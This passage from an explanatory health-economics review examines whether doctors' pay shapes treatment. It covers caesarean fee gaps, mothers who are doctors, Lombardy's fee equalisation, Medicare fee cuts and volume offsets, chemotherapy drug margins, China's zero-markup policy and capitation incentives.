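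Grant (2009), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, repeated the analysis with the same data and method and got a much smaller estimate. The original sample had mistakenly left out several births, and restoring them lowered the estimate somewhat. The larger problem was that fees and caesareans had followed trends that happened to coincide. Grant concluded that an extra $1,000 for a caesarean raises the rate by about one percentage point, or 0.1 points per $100. Inflation between the two papers is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their estimates.

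Alexander (2015), in *Does Physician Pay Affect Procedure Choice and Patient Health?*, studied the same question using many more births. She asked state Medicaid offices for their old fee schedules and got them from 36 states and Washington, D.C., for various years between 1990 and 2008. Medicaid paid doctors on average $135 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, but the gap varied widely between states and years. Birth records did not list the insurer, so Alexander predicted who was on Medicaid from characteristics such as age, education and marital status. She included only women with no previous caesarean.

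In counties with many Medicaid patients, a $100 wider fee gap was associated with a caesarean rate 0.58 percentage points higher among these women, on a base of 14.8 percent. This is close to the 1999 estimate. Across all the women she expected to be on Medicaid, the estimate was only 0.13 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Alexander's most interesting check uses hospitals run by the armed forces and the Indian Health Service, whose doctors earn a salary and so gain nothing from a wider fee gap. In counties with such a hospital, the gap had almost no effect. If the fee drives the decision, the effect should be smaller in those counties, but only by a bit less than half, because on average 43 percent of their births took place in the salaried hospital. The estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a drop of that size, but the counties may also differ in some other way,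 as she concedes.

The comparison with privately insured mothers, whose doctors' pay did not depend on Medicaid fees, is also not clear-cut. The effect was close to zero for these mothers as a whole, but in the counties with many Medicaid patients it was 0.50 points, nearly as large as for the Medicaid mothers. The margin of error around that 0.50 easily extends to zero.

Canadian records of nearly five million births suggest that doubling what a doctor receives for a caesarean relative to a vaginal birth raises the chance of a caesarean by 5.6 percentage points, a moderate effect. Only obstetricians responded to the fees; general practitioners, who depend less on deliveries for their income, did not. Together, these studies make it likely that a wider fee gap leads to more caesareans, but the largest estimates of how many more are several times the smallest.

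### Mothers who are doctors

Johnson and Rehavi tested more closely whether obstetricians exploit patients' ignorance by comparing mothers who are doctors with other mothers. In the version of their paper published in 2016, they linked Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors. They found 3,286 first-time mothers who were doctors and compared them with other mothers in families where at least one parent had a college degree.

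In most Californian hospitals, where a caesarean paid better, mothers who were doctors were 2.14 percentage points less likely to have one, a difference of about 7 percent. In Texas the difference was 2.79 points, or 8.5 percent. The paper's abstract rounds the difference up to "approximately 10 percent", which is why other writers quote a larger effect.

In California, doctors giving birth had fewer caesareans than other women, and the difference came entirely from operations after labour had begun. Doctors were as likely as other women to have a planned caesarean, so a general dislike of surgery is a poor explanation. They were also more likely to have their labour induced, so they were not avoiding other interventions. Some chose different hospitals, but most of the gap remained between women at the same hospital. In Texas, it remained among patients of the same obstetrician.

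Texas also recorded the specialties of mothers who were doctors. Those whose work was relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points below those of mothers who were not doctors, compared with about 1 point for doctors in other fields. This difference suggests that obstetricians were not merely being courteous to colleagues, since courtesy should have benefited a geriatrician as much as a paediatrician.

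Johnson and Rehavi then looked at hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides the care itself. The HMO paid nearly all its doctors a salary and offered more to medical groups that stayed under budget, so a caesarean cost it money. Mothers who were not doctors had caesarean rates almost 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both places. Within the HMO's hospitals, the caesarean rate was therefore about 3.5 percentage points higher for mothers who were doctors than for other mothers.

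A preference for natural birth cannot explain this reversal, which is the best evidence of inducement in childbirth. This evidence is limited because the HMO group contained only 520 doctors. Women also choose their insurer, and those who are doctors may do so for reasons missing from the records. Johnson and Rehavi found the same pattern among women who gave birth at their nearest hospital, though their estimates were less precise.

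### Paying the same for either birth

If a fee gap leads to extra caesareans, closing it should prevent some of them. Several payers have tried equalising the fees. *Fee Equalization and Appropriate Health Care* (Barili, Bertoli and Grembi, 2020) studies the Italian region of Lombardy and collects results from elsewhere.

| Payer | Change in fees | Change in caesareans |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross, California, 1990s | Caesarean down 18%, vaginal up 3% | 0.7% fewer |
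| National Health Insurance, Taiwan, 2005 | Vaginal raised to the caesarean fee | No effect in the following months |
| Lombardy, 2005 | Vaginal raised to the caesarean fee, up 4.2% for births without complications | 2.5% fewer, for about a year |
| Medicaid, Minnesota, 2009 | Caesarean down 33%, vaginal up 12.2% | 3.24% fewer |
| National Health Service, England, 2013 | Caesarean down, vaginal up | Less than 2% fewer |

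Barili and colleagues treat the Minnesota figure as comparable with their own 2.5 percent. If the Minnesota figure is in percentage points, the proportional fall was several times larger and was the largest in the table.

The size of the response has little to do with the size of the change in fees. Taiwan raised its fee for a vaginal birth in a large hospital by 86 percent, from NT$18,268 to NT$33,969, and there was no response in the next few months, even though the theory favours raising the lower fee. Lombardy did the same with €70 per birth and got a response. Zahroh and colleagues call Taiwan's equalisation effective in their discussion, but in their results they credit only Italy with a possible reduction from this kind of reform.

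Taiwan's fee schedule may partly explain the failure. Until 2005 the insurer paid only the vaginal-birth fee for a caesarean performed at the mother's request, and she paid the difference. Raising that fee also raised the insurer's payment for requested caesareans. The reform may therefore have made the operation cheaper for women who wanted it while making vaginal births more attractive to doctors.

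Equal fees for caesarean and vaginal births also leave margins unequal, and which is more profitable depends on who receives the fee. An obstetrician who receives it herself still earns more per hour from a caesarean if it is quicker. A hospital has to pay for the operating theatre, the anaesthetist and a longer stay, so at equal fees it may earn more from a vaginal birth. Barili and colleagues point out that in Lombardy, where doctors were salaried and the hospital received the fee, it was uncertain whether caesareans had been more profitable even before the reform.

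### What Lombardy paid for each caesarean avoided

Barili and colleagues compared births in Lombardy from 2002 to 2008 with births in neighbouring Veneto, which did not equalise its fees. Before the reform, 28 percent of births in Lombardy were caesareans, so a 2.5 percent fall is about 0.7 percentage points. The fall came from caesareans without complications and was present among low-risk mothers. Complications in vaginal births did not increase. Lower-quality hospitals and hospitals short of beds responded most.

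Their estimate of the cost is simple. After the reform, hospitals in Lombardy carried out 278,472 vaginal births without complications, and the region paid €70 extra for each of them, or €19,493,040 in all. Hospitals also performed 126,025 caesareans without complications. Barili and colleagues estimate that this number was 2.6 percent lower than it would have been, so the reform prevented 3,364 operations:

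126,025 ÷ 0.974 − 126,025 ≈ 3,364

€19,493,040 ÷ 3,364 ≈ €5,795 for each caesarean avoided

This is more than three times what the region paid for an uncomplicated birth. The reform was expensive because Lombardy paid the extra €70 for every vaginal birth, including the great majority that would have been vaginal anyway. The region also saved nothing in fees when a woman avoided a caesarean, because it now paid the hospital the same for either type of birth.

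The cost per avoided caesarean rises over time, because caesareans returned to their old level in about a year but the higher fee stayed. If 2.6 percent is the average drop over all the years after the reform, €5,795 is right for that period, and each later year adds about €5 million in spending with no further benefit. If 2.6 percent describes the drop only while it lasted, the calculation counts far too many avoided operations. A drop that lasted one year out of four would mean about 840 avoided operations, at roughly €23,000 each.

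The calculation also puts no value on health. Avoiding a caesarean may spare a woman trouble in later pregnancies, but Barili and colleagues could not follow mothers long enough to measure this. They conclude that money plays a marginal part in the overuse of caesareans. This is reasonable for Lombardy, but the reform removed a payment gap of only €70, from hospitals with salaried doctors. The result is less informative about private obstetricians who earn several hundred dollars more by operating.

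### Targets, penalties and bonuses

Other governments tied payment to the caesarean rate itself. Zahroh and colleagues describe a Turkish policy that gave health workers full pay if their rate was 15 percent or lower and reduced pay if it was higher. The rate fell, but the evidence is very weak. Georgia introduced financial penalties as part of a wider package, and caesareans there may also have become rarer, with more induced labours and more deliveries by forceps or vacuum. Any such target gives a doctor who is close to the limit near the end of the year a reason to persist with a vaginal birth when the woman needs a caesarean.

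South Korea's Value Incentive Program raised fees by 1 to 5 percent for hospitals that performed well and cut them by as much for those that performed badly. Zahroh and colleagues list it as a scheme after which caesareans increased, but the study they cite compares rates before and after the programme ended. If caesareans rose once the bonuses stopped, the bonuses may have been holding them down, which would be evidence in favour of incentives.

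Iran's Health Transformation Plan set limits on caesarean rates, paid bonuses to health workers, made birth free for mothers and improved maternity wards. Of the seven studies that have evaluated it, two reported fewer caesareans, one reported more, one found no change, and three were inconclusive. Because the plan combined these measures, even a clear fall in caesareans would not have shown whether the bonuses were responsible.

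Paying one price for the whole episode has also had mixed results. Caesareans may have fallen when a Chinese rural insurance scheme moved from separate fees to a single payment per birth. One study found that Korea's case payments reduced caesareans, and another found no change. In the Chinese city of Wuxi, the rate may have risen after the insurer introduced capitation, which ought to discourage expensive operations. The same reform abolished the mothers' share of the bill, so they had less reason to turn down a caesarean.

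Of the 24 attempts in the review, 13 were followed by a fall in caesareans, seven by a rise, and four by no change or mixed results. Zahroh and colleagues rate the certainty of all the evidence as low or very low, partly because the rating system starts every study without random assignment at "low" and raises it only if several studies agree or the effect is very large. The low ratings are also fair, because the most common design was a comparison of hospitals before and after a reform, and caesarean rates change for many other reasons.

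Packages of measures that did not rely mainly on fees had the most consistent results, and five of the six may have reduced caesareans. These five typically combined rules with training, published or audited rates, and more involvement of the women. The sixth, in Spain, offered training and new protocols but held nobody accountable for the rate, and caesareans there seem to have gone up. A Brazilian programme reported fewer caesareans and fewer deaths among mothers and newborns, but more newborns with breathing problems, and it was not cost-effective.

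### Whether fewer caesareans are better

All these reforms assume that doctors perform too many caesareans. Alexander found evidence against this for poorer women. When Medicaid widened the fee gap by $100, deaths in the first year of life fell by six per 10,000 births among babies whose mothers she expected to be on Medicaid, or about 6 percent of all such deaths. She found no such fall among babies of privately insured mothers, and the effect was smaller in counties with a salaried hospital. In counties with many Medicaid patients, it was about twice as large for high-risk pregnancies, where a caesarean is most likely to help.

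These women were probably getting too few caesareans. They were in worse health than privately insured women; about 19 percent smoked during pregnancy, for example, compared with 5 percent of the privately insured. Yet 14.9 percent had a first caesarean, compared with 21.4 percent of the privately insured. In such a group, a higher fee may lead obstetricians to perform caesareans on women who need them and would otherwise have gone without.

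It is hard to accept that the extra caesareans alone prevented these deaths, though, because surgery could not plausibly save so many babies per operation. In counties with many Medicaid patients, the wider gap led to 58 more caesareans and six fewer deaths per 10,000 births, which would mean that one baby was saved for every ten extra operations. Across all the Medicaid mothers, it led to only about 13 more caesareans and the same six fewer deaths, or one baby saved for every two extra operations.

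Something else probably changed along with the fee gap. For instance, better-paid obstetricians may have become more willing to take Medicaid patients. Women in counties with many Medicaid patients did have slightly more prenatal visits when the gap was wider. Alexander prefers the direct explanation to this one because the extra visits were few and went mainly to low-risk women. She also had no data on the health of the mothers, who bear most of the risks of surgery.

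Even if surgery accounts for only part of the fall in deaths, cutting the caesarean fee for poor women may also prevent operations that are needed. Other results point to the same risk. Zahroh and colleagues report that Minnesota's reform may have led to more heavy bleeding after birth. In the HMO's hospitals in California, serious tears were 3.4 percentage points more common among mothers who were not doctors than among similar mothers elsewhere, and heavy bleeding was 1.8 points more common. More of their babies needed help with breathing, although fewer had infections.

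Mothers who were doctors, on the other hand, had fewer caesareans in ordinary hospitals. They also had fewer infections, and fewer serious tears even though more of them gave birth vaginally, which is when tears happen. Slightly fewer of their babies needed a breathing tube. Well-informed, well-insured women seem to gain from avoiding some caesareans, while some poorer women may not be getting caesareans they need, so a single national target for the caesarean rate cannot help both groups.

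Some women ask for a caesarean, but Zahroh and colleagues put their share at under 10 percent, and most women prefer a vaginal birth. Requests therefore cannot explain why a quarter or a third of babies in many countries are born by caesarean. A woman who understands the risks and still chooses surgery has not been induced, however much her obstetrician earns from it, but hospital records do not always show that she asked for it. In Taiwan, women had to pay the extra cost of a requested caesarean, so a doctor could save a patient money by recording a medical reason. The insurer tried to prevent this with fines of 100 times the false claim.

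## Fee changes and drug margins in the rest of medicine

Doctors in most other specialties have more ways than obstetricians to respond when a fee changes. They can ask a patient to come back, order a scan, switch to a more expensive drug, or bill the same kind of visit as more complex. A payer that cuts a fee may therefore save less than it expected, because doctors provide or bill for more. Or it may save more than expected, because doctors provide the service less often, and some patients may then go without care they need.

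Most of the evidence comes from Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Medicare sets its own fees, changes them often, and pays for a large part of many doctors' work. Researchers have found both responses to these changes.

### When lower fees brought more services

Until 1976, Medicare set separate ceilings on doctors' fees in ten regions of Colorado. It then set one statewide ceiling per specialty, which favoured rural doctors over those in Denver. Rice and McCall (1982), in *Changes in Medicare Reimbursement in Colorado*, compared what 1,318 general practitioners, internists and general surgeons billed before and after the change. Denver doctors lost only in relative terms. The ceiling for general practitioners there rose by 2.9 percent in a year when the average rise across the state was 8.6 percent.

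Rice and McCall measured the intensity of each service in relative value units, a scale on which a long examination counts for more than a quick check. They estimated that a 10 percent cut in pay led general practitioners to bill for services that were 8.7 percent more intensive. The increase was a little under 6 percent for internists and surgeons. Patients may not have noticed, since 8.7 percent amounted to about a tenth of a short follow-up visit. Doctors also choose which description of a visit to bill for, which Rice and McCall point out is an easy way to recover income. They found no change in laboratory tests or X-rays.

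Thomas Rice's better-known 1983 paper studied the same reform. According to Johnson, it found that a 10 percent fee cut led to 6.1 percent more medical services and 2.7 percent more surgery. Johnson doubts these figures for two reasons. The data cover too few years to rule out that Denver and the rest of the state were already on different trends. And because Medicare patients pay part of the fee themselves, a lower fee may have made them more willing to see a doctor.

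A 1989 law cut Medicare's fees for procedures that it treated as overpriced. Nguyen and Derrick (1997), in *Physician Behavioral-Response to a Medicare Price Reduction*, found that doctors increased volume enough to recover about 40 cents of every dollar they lost to the cuts. Practices without significant cuts did not change their behavior. According to Johnson, the response was statistically significant only among the fifth of doctors with the largest cuts.

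Heart surgeons recovered more of their lost income after an earlier law, passed in 1987, reduced Medicare's fee for coronary bypass surgery. *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, from the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, reports Winnie Yip's study of 232 surgeons in New York and Washington State in 1987 and 1989. The surgeons made up about 70 percent of the loss by performing more bypasses, and more of the costlier kind that involves four vessels instead of three. They did this with privately insured patients too, although Medicare's cut did not apply to them.

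Because it includes private patients, this study is better evidence of an income effect than the earlier ones. Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on CABG Surgeries* (2010), a blog post about Yip's paper, adds that the increase in private operations did not depend on how private fees compared with Medicare's, as it should have if surgeons had simply been moving towards whoever paid better. Johnson also notes that the surgeons who lost most increased their volume most. But the surgeon records how many vessels an operation involved, so upcoding could account for some of the apparent shift to bigger operations. Yip also had no data on the treatments that bypass surgery replaces.

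In its *Physician Volume & Intensity Response Memorandum* (1998), the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, gave an example of upcoding by an eye practice in North Dakota. Between 1994 and 1996, Medicare's fees for the practice's services fell by an average of 17 percent, mainly because of cuts for cataract surgery, but the practice's Medicare revenue fell by only 4 percent. Its office visits rose by 8 percent, but its revenue from them rose by 83 percent. In 1994 it billed 129 follow-up visits at the top rate of about $73 and 865 at lower rates. In 1996 it billed 595 at the top rate and 409 at lower rates. The patients' eye problems are unlikely to have become that much more complex in two years. HCFA chose this practice as an illustration, so it is a poor guide to what a typical practice did.

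### Chemotherapy after the drug margin fell

American cancer doctors buy many chemotherapy drugs, give them to patients in their own offices and bill the insurer. In the early 2000s they earned a generous margin on these drugs, because Medicare paid 95 percent of a list price (85 percent in 2004) while doctors could buy many of them for 13 to 34 percent below list and a few for much less.

In January 2005, Medicare began paying manufacturers' average sales price for each drug, plus 6 percent. Across all the drugs that cancer doctors billed to Medicare, payment fell from 22 percent to 6 percent above cost. At those rates, the margin on a drug that cost the doctor $1,000 would fall from $220 to $60.

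In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Jacobson and Newhouse (2010) describe their study, with two colleagues, of more than 222,000 Medicare patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. The share who received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose from 16.5 percent before the change to 18.9 percent afterwards, although many people had feared that doctors would stop offering it. Nearly all of the increase took place in doctors' offices, where the doctor earns the margin, and it began abruptly when the new rates took effect.

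The study has no comparison group, so other events around January 2005 could have contributed to the increase. One common drug, carboplatin, had just lost its patent, and its margin probably stayed high for some months. But almost two thirds of the increase was among patients whose treatment did not include carboplatin. Patients also owed 20 percent of the price, so the lower price might have made them more willing to accept treatment. Jacobson and Newhouse doubt this, because doctors seem to have collected that share less often when their margins were high. Some patients may therefore have paid more after the price fell.

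Doctors gave more chemotherapy when margins fell, but they also shifted toward drugs that earned them more. They used less carboplatin and paclitaxel, which had lost most of their profit, and somewhat more of the expensive drug docetaxel. A flat 6 percent markup favours expensive drugs, because it yields $6 on a drug that costs $100 and $120 on one that costs $2,000. Jacobson and Newhouse explain the two results by how much income was at stake. Medicare chemotherapy made up a large part of these doctors' income, so the income effect outweighed the substitution effect. Any single drug contributed less, so for each drug the substitution effect could be larger.

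Even so, the extra treatment was not necessarily bad for patients, since doctors may have stopped withholding chemotherapy from people it could help.

### When higher fees brought more services

The best evidence for the opposite response comes from a national reform much like Colorado's. Medicare calculates a doctor's fee by multiplying a national dollar amount by the service's relative value units and by a factor for local costs. In 1997 it merged the 210 areas for which it set local factors into 89. Fees rose in counties merged with more expensive neighbours and fell in those merged with cheaper ones, for reasons that had little to do with residents' health.

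In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (2014), Clemens and Gottlieb followed a 5 percent sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. Fees rose by an average of 1.8 percent in 1,202 counties and fell by an average of 1.5 percent in 258. Where Medicare paid 2 percent more, doctors eventually provided about 3 percent more care per patient.

The response took several years to develop. For each 1 percent of extra pay, care rose by about 0.8 percent in the first two years, 2.0 percent in the next two and 1.5 percent after that. Only the 2.0 percent estimate is statistically significant at the usual level. The headline result is based on the 1.5 percent estimate, whose confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 3 percent. Care had not been growing faster beforehand in the counties that gained, so an existing trend is less likely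 to explain the result.

To explain the delay, Clemens and Gottlieb suggest that higher fees encourage doctors to invest in equipment, which lowers the cost of each further service. Suppose a practice is paid $100 for a typical service that costs it $50 to provide. A 2 percent fee rise lifts its margin from $50 to $52, a 4 percent increase. If the practice also responds by buying a scanner, and its average cost per service falls to $45, the margin becomes $57, 14 percent above the original. The scanner costs money, but a practice that owns one has a stronger reason to use it. Consistent with this, doctors who were not radiologists provided only 13 percent of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase in scans where fees rose, though the estimates are imprecise.

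The extra care consisted largely of services that doctors can choose whether to provide. Elective procedures such as cataract removal and joint replacement made up a third of all care but about two thirds of the extra care. Where fees rose, patients with broken hips had more office visits but were no more likely to have the hip repaired, presumably because surgeons were already repairing nearly all broken hips. Patients with back pain had more office visits and physiotherapy. Clemens and Gottlieb detected no increase in spinal surgery, which is riskier, but their estimate was too imprecise to show that surgery responds less than visits do. Patients with heart disease also received more care, with no clear effect on survival or heart attacks.

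Cabral, Carey and Miller (2025), in *The Impact of Provider Payments on Health Care Utilization of Low-Income Individuals*, studied a larger and more narrowly targeted fee increase. About a fifth of Medicare patients are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well. Medicare pays most of their doctor's bill, and Medicaid is supposed to cover the share that other patients pay themselves, but it often pays only part of that share or none of it. Doctors may not bill these patients for the rest, so they used to earn less from them than from richer patients with the same complaint. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 narrowed this gap for visits to primary care doctors.

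Total pay for the visits rose by 6.5 percent, and the patients received 6.3 percent more of the affected services, starting in the month the higher pay took effect. Cabral and colleagues estimate that care increased by 1.2 percent for each 1 percent of extra pay, although dividing 6.3 by 6.5 gives a little under 1. The share of these patients who went a whole year without such a visit fell by almost 9 percent. Before the reform, poorer patients had been more likely than others to go without one, and the reform reversed that difference.

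Since these patients paid nothing either way, the change must have come from the doctors. Cabral and colleagues found that all the extra visits were to doctors the patient had already seen. The doctors may have found time for people who had struggled to get an appointment, or they may have called people back more often than necessary. Fewer patients went without any visit, which suggests that better access was at least part of the explanation. Neither this study nor Clemens and Gottlieb's shows that doctors misled anyone, because a well-informed patient might also have accepted the extra appointments.

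### Why the sign differs

In the standard model, a fee cut leads physicians to provide more of a service if they feel the loss of income strongly enough, and less of it otherwise. The size of the income loss explains much of the disagreement. According to Healthcare Economist, bypass operations made up 41 percent of the practice volume of the surgeons Yip studied, and Medicare covered 51 percent of those operations, so the cut affected about a fifth of their work. HCFA reports that Yip found no significant response for ten other procedures whose fees the 1987 law had reduced.

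The doctors in the two studies of higher fees had much less income at stake. Clemens and Gottlieb report that private insurance pays for more than twice as much of the relevant care as Medicare. A 1.8 percent rise in Medicare's fees therefore adds at most 0.6 percent to a typical practice's revenue. They also estimate that the doctor's own work accounts for 40 percent of the cost of a service. If the other costs stay the same, 0.6 percent more revenue means about 1.5 percent more income, which is hardly enough to change how much a doctor values an extra dollar. In Cabral and colleagues' study, the same doctors' other patients received the same amount of care as before. If the doctors had felt noticeably richer, they should have pressed less care on those patients too.

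Colorado does not fit this explanation. Rice and McCall estimated that the reform lowered Medicare's payments to Denver doctors by 1.3 to 2.7 percent, depending on specialty, relative to what they would otherwise have received. This change was about as small as those Clemens and Gottlieb studied and had a similar cause, but care changed in the opposite direction. Colorado's rural doctors billed for less intensive services when their pay went up.

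Part of the conflict may arise because Rice and McCall measured pay in dollars per relative value unit and care in relative value units per service. If a doctor's claims overstated the units, pay would look lower and care more intensive even if neither had changed. Time may also matter. The Colorado data cover two years, and Clemens and Gottlieb's estimate for their first two years is too imprecise to rule out a small response in the Colorado direction. A doctor who loses income can add visits within weeks, but deciding whether to replace an old scanner takes longer. However, the response in Cabral and colleagues' study was immediate, so a difference between the short and the long run cannot explain the whole conflict.

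Clemens and Gottlieb's study is the more credible of the two on merged fee areas, because it covers most of the country, compares counties within the same state and checks for earlier trends. A study of doctors' practices in 2000 and 2001, summarised in Healthcare Economist's *Medicare Fees and Physicians’ Medicare Service Volume* (2010), also concluded that volume rises and falls with Medicare's fees and that fee cuts therefore save money. But it found that doctors with an apparent incentive to induce demand seemed to change their mix of services to obtain better effective fees.

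Doctors may also respond differently to fee cuts and fee rises. Those used to a certain income may work hard to recover it after a cut but feel no need to give up the extra income from a rise. The studies reviewed here can't settle this. Nguyen and Derrick's data contained no practices whose fees went up, and Clemens and Gottlieb could not distinguish responses to rises from responses to cuts with any precision.

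The kind of service seems to affect the size of the change in care more than its direction. In Colorado, surgery responded less than half as strongly to a fee cut as medical services did, and after 1997 elective care responded most strongly to the change in fees. In both cases doctors made the largest changes where they could most easily justify them, as one would expect if they want income but dislike giving bad advice.

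### How Medicare budgets for the response

To forecast how a fee change will affect spending, Medicare's actuaries have to assume whether doctors will respond by providing more care or less. For years they assumed that doctors would recover half the revenue lost to a fee cut by providing more services and more intensive ones, but would not respond to a fee rise. If a cut would have reduced a practice's Medicare revenue from $10,000 to $9,000, the actuaries expected the practice to bill for another $500. They call this recovery a volume offset. In a 1998 memorandum, HCFA's actuaries recommended lowering the offset for cuts to 30 percent and keeping it at zero for rises.

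The actuaries had only limited evidence of their own for the round number. They compared price and volume changes for a 5 percent sample of doctors between 1994 and 1996, and found an offset of 31 percent for fee cuts. Nearly all of this came from the second year. The estimate for the first year was minus 14 percent, meaning that volume fell along with fees, but it was not statistically significant. The estimate for fee rises was 13 percent, also not significant. The actuaries acknowledged that it might not differ from the figure for cuts, so their data gave little support to treating the two differently. They relied partly on earlier studies, including Nguyen and Derrick's, most of which had examined only cuts.

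The table shows what a 10 percent cut in all Medicare fees would do under different assumptions. The last row applies Clemens and Gottlieb's result to a much larger change than the small ones they observed, so it is only a rough guide.

| Assumed response to a 10% fee cut | Change in services | Change in Medicare's spending |
|---|---|---|
| No response | None | −10% |
| 30% offset, recommended by HCFA | +3.3% | −7% |
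| 40 cents recovered per dollar, from Nguyen and Derrick | +4.4% | −6% |
| Rice's estimate for medical services, from Johnson | +6.1% | −4.5% |
| 1.5% less care per 1% less pay, from Clemens and Gottlieb | −15% | −23.5% |

The cut saves Medicare money even with the largest offset in the table, but less than half the amount a simple calculation gives. If Clemens and Gottlieb are right, it saves more than twice the calculated amount, and the risk is that patients lose care they need.

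Assuming that doctors do more when fees are cut, but don't change their volume when fees rise, also makes it look expensive to move money between specialties. Suppose Medicare takes $1 billion from surgical fees and adds it to the fees for office visits. Under the 1998 assumptions, surgeons will recover $300 million by doing more, and the doctors whose fees rise will do as much as before. The transfer therefore appears to cost $300 million, and if Medicare has to keep total spending level, it must cut everyone's fees to offset that amount.

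Medicare still makes such balancing adjustments. The American Medical Association's *2026 MPFS Proposed Rule Summary* reports that changes in the values of particular services allowed a 0.49 percent increase in the national dollar amount for 2026. Clemens and Gottlieb wrote in 2014 that federal budgeting used 30 to 50 percent as the assumed offset.

The choice of estimate matters even for small fee changes. In July 2026, Medicare proposed to lower the national dollar amount used to set most doctors' fees by 1.68 percent in 2027, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* (2026). Such a cut would reduce spending on these services by about 1.2 percent with a 30 percent offset, or by about 4.2 percent with Clemens and Gottlieb's long-run estimate.

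Long-run totals appear to support the actuaries, but they are weak evidence of how doctors responded to fees. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026*, an analysis published in 2026, cites official figures showing that Medicare's spending per patient on doctors' services roughly doubled through greater volume and intensity, while fee increases stayed low. New treatments and sicker patients would have raised volume whatever happened to fees.

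### When one source of profit disappears

A payer that cuts the margin on one service also has to monitor others, because doctors may supply more of them. Between 1992 and 1994, Medicare cut its fee for cataract extraction by 17.4 percent. Mitchell, Hadley and Gaskin estimated that eye doctors supplied about 5 percent more of their other services for each 10 percent cut in the cataract fee, according to Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on Cataract Surgeries* (2010). At that rate, Medicare's cut would have increased those other services by nearly 9 percent, and counting only cataract operations would have overestimated the saving.

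A much larger example comes from China, where public hospitals used to earn a mark-up on the drugs their doctors prescribed. The government then ordered hospitals to sell drugs at cost. Because the order took effect at different times in different hospitals, Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Physician-Induced Demand: Evidence from China's Drug Price Zero-Markup Policy*, could compare hospitals already under it with those not yet covered.

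Drug spending per admission fell by 47 percent after the ban on mark-ups. Lower prices explain part of the fall, but only an enormous mark-up could explain all of it, so doctors must also have prescribed fewer or cheaper drugs. Patients and insurers saved almost nothing, because spending on other services rose by nearly as much as drug spending fell. Fang and colleagues found much the same when they totalled spending by doctor or by hospital.

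They interpret this as inducement. In their model, banning the mark-up lowers demand for drugs and raises demand for other services only if doctors were already inducing some of the demand for both. The model also predicts a change in the number of patients, and hospitals under the ban did treat fewer. Readmissions hardly changed, which suggests that patients had not needed the extra drugs before the ban and did not benefit much from the extra services after it, though readmission is a crude measure of health.

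The result is strong evidence that hospitals protected their income, but weaker evidence about what doctors told patients. Spending on services can rise because each one costs more, even if doctors don't provide more of them. A hospital that needs to replace lost revenue can also push its doctors towards tests and procedures they sincerely consider useful. Either way, the ban made drugs less profitable but didn't help patients judge what they needed, so the problem moved from drugs to other hospital services.

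### What doctors advise when they profit from the choice

Claims data record what doctors billed, which can depend as much on their beliefs as on money. Currie and colleagues describe a study that divided American doctors by how they said they would treat severely ill patients. Where the share of doctors who favoured aggressive treatment beyond the guidelines was one standard deviation higher, annual spending on elderly heart attack patients was 13 percent higher, but survival was no better. These doctors may have believed in what they recommended. In a later study of the same doctors, their preferences mattered less for privately insured patients. Its authors suspect this is because private fees vary more, so price has more influence.

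The Chinese experiment in which actors posed as patients measures doctors' advice more directly, although the doctors may have responded to what the patients seemed to want rather than to what the patients knew. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by comparing doctors who profit by different amounts from the same recommendation, without changing anything about the patient. Johnson reviews several studies of this kind. In Japan, doctors both prescribe and dispense drugs, and their prescriptions respond to the mark-up on each drug. American doctors who own a share in a scanner, a testing facility or a surgical centre recommend its services more often than doctors who do not.

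But doctors who think highly of scans are more likely to buy a scanner, and they would have ordered more scans anyway. One study that Johnson cites found that doctors used MRI more after they acquired a machine, which suggests that prior enthusiasm doesn't fully explain the difference. Convenience may still play a part, since patients are more likely to have a scan down the corridor than one they must book across town.

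Some cardiologists only diagnose, and refer patients elsewhere if an artery needs opening. Others can do the procedure themselves, so they face the same conflict of interest as the surgeon who examines a painful knee and then operates on it. Johnson reports that patients who see the second kind are more likely to have the procedure. This is consistent with inducement, but these cardiologists may also sincerely trust the procedure more than those who don't perform it.

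## Capitation and salary

Salary and capitation both remove the financial motive to overtreat, but only capitation creates a financial motive to undertreat. A cardiologist on a salary earns the same whether or not she recommends opening an artery. Under capitation, an insurer pays her practice a fixed sum per registered patient, so the practice loses money on every procedure it carries out.

### What a doctor gains by doing less

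A capitated practice keeps whatever it doesn't spend on its patients, while a salaried doctor who does less for a patient saves only effort. If the waiting room is full, she may not save any effort either, because she just sees the next patient sooner. According to *Time is money*, a study of Norwegian general practitioners (GPs), a fixed salary gives doctors no direct financial incentive for any particular behaviour, and they often provide fewer services under it.

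Capitation also gives doctors a reason to register more patients and keep them satisfied. *Assessing the Evidence on HMO Performance* makes this point about health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which collect a fixed payment per member. An HMO earns more in the short run by providing less care, but it loses members if it "noticeably underserves them". Patients notice a three-week wait more easily than a test that nobody ordered, so competition for members protects them better against delays than against missed diagnoses.

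A doctor can also do less by referring the patient to someone else. Suppose that removing a wart costs a GP $30 in time and materials, writing a referral costs her $5, and a skin specialist would charge the insurer $120. If her capitation payment covers only her own work, she saves $25 by referring the patient, and the insurer pays the specialist $120. If she pays half of the specialist's bill, a referral costs her $65, so removing the wart herself is cheaper. Under either arrangement, she spends the least by telling the patient that the wart will go away on its own. A salaried GP bears none of these costs, but a referral still takes her less time than removing the wart.

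Patients who need a lot of care are unprofitable under capitation. A practice that receives $400 a year for every child makes $300 on a child who costs $100 and loses $2,600 on one with severe asthma who costs $3,000. Payers try to correct this by paying more for patients they expect to be expensive. Newhouse, Sloss and Manning (1993) found that about 35 percent of the variation in children's yearly outpatient spending was potentially predictable. Age and sex explained only 5 percent of that predictable part, and measures of health explained 25 percent. Adding the child's earlier use of care raised the share explained to between 65 and 70 percent. But basing the payment on earlier use rewards practices for having provided more care, which brings back some of the incentive of fee-for-service.

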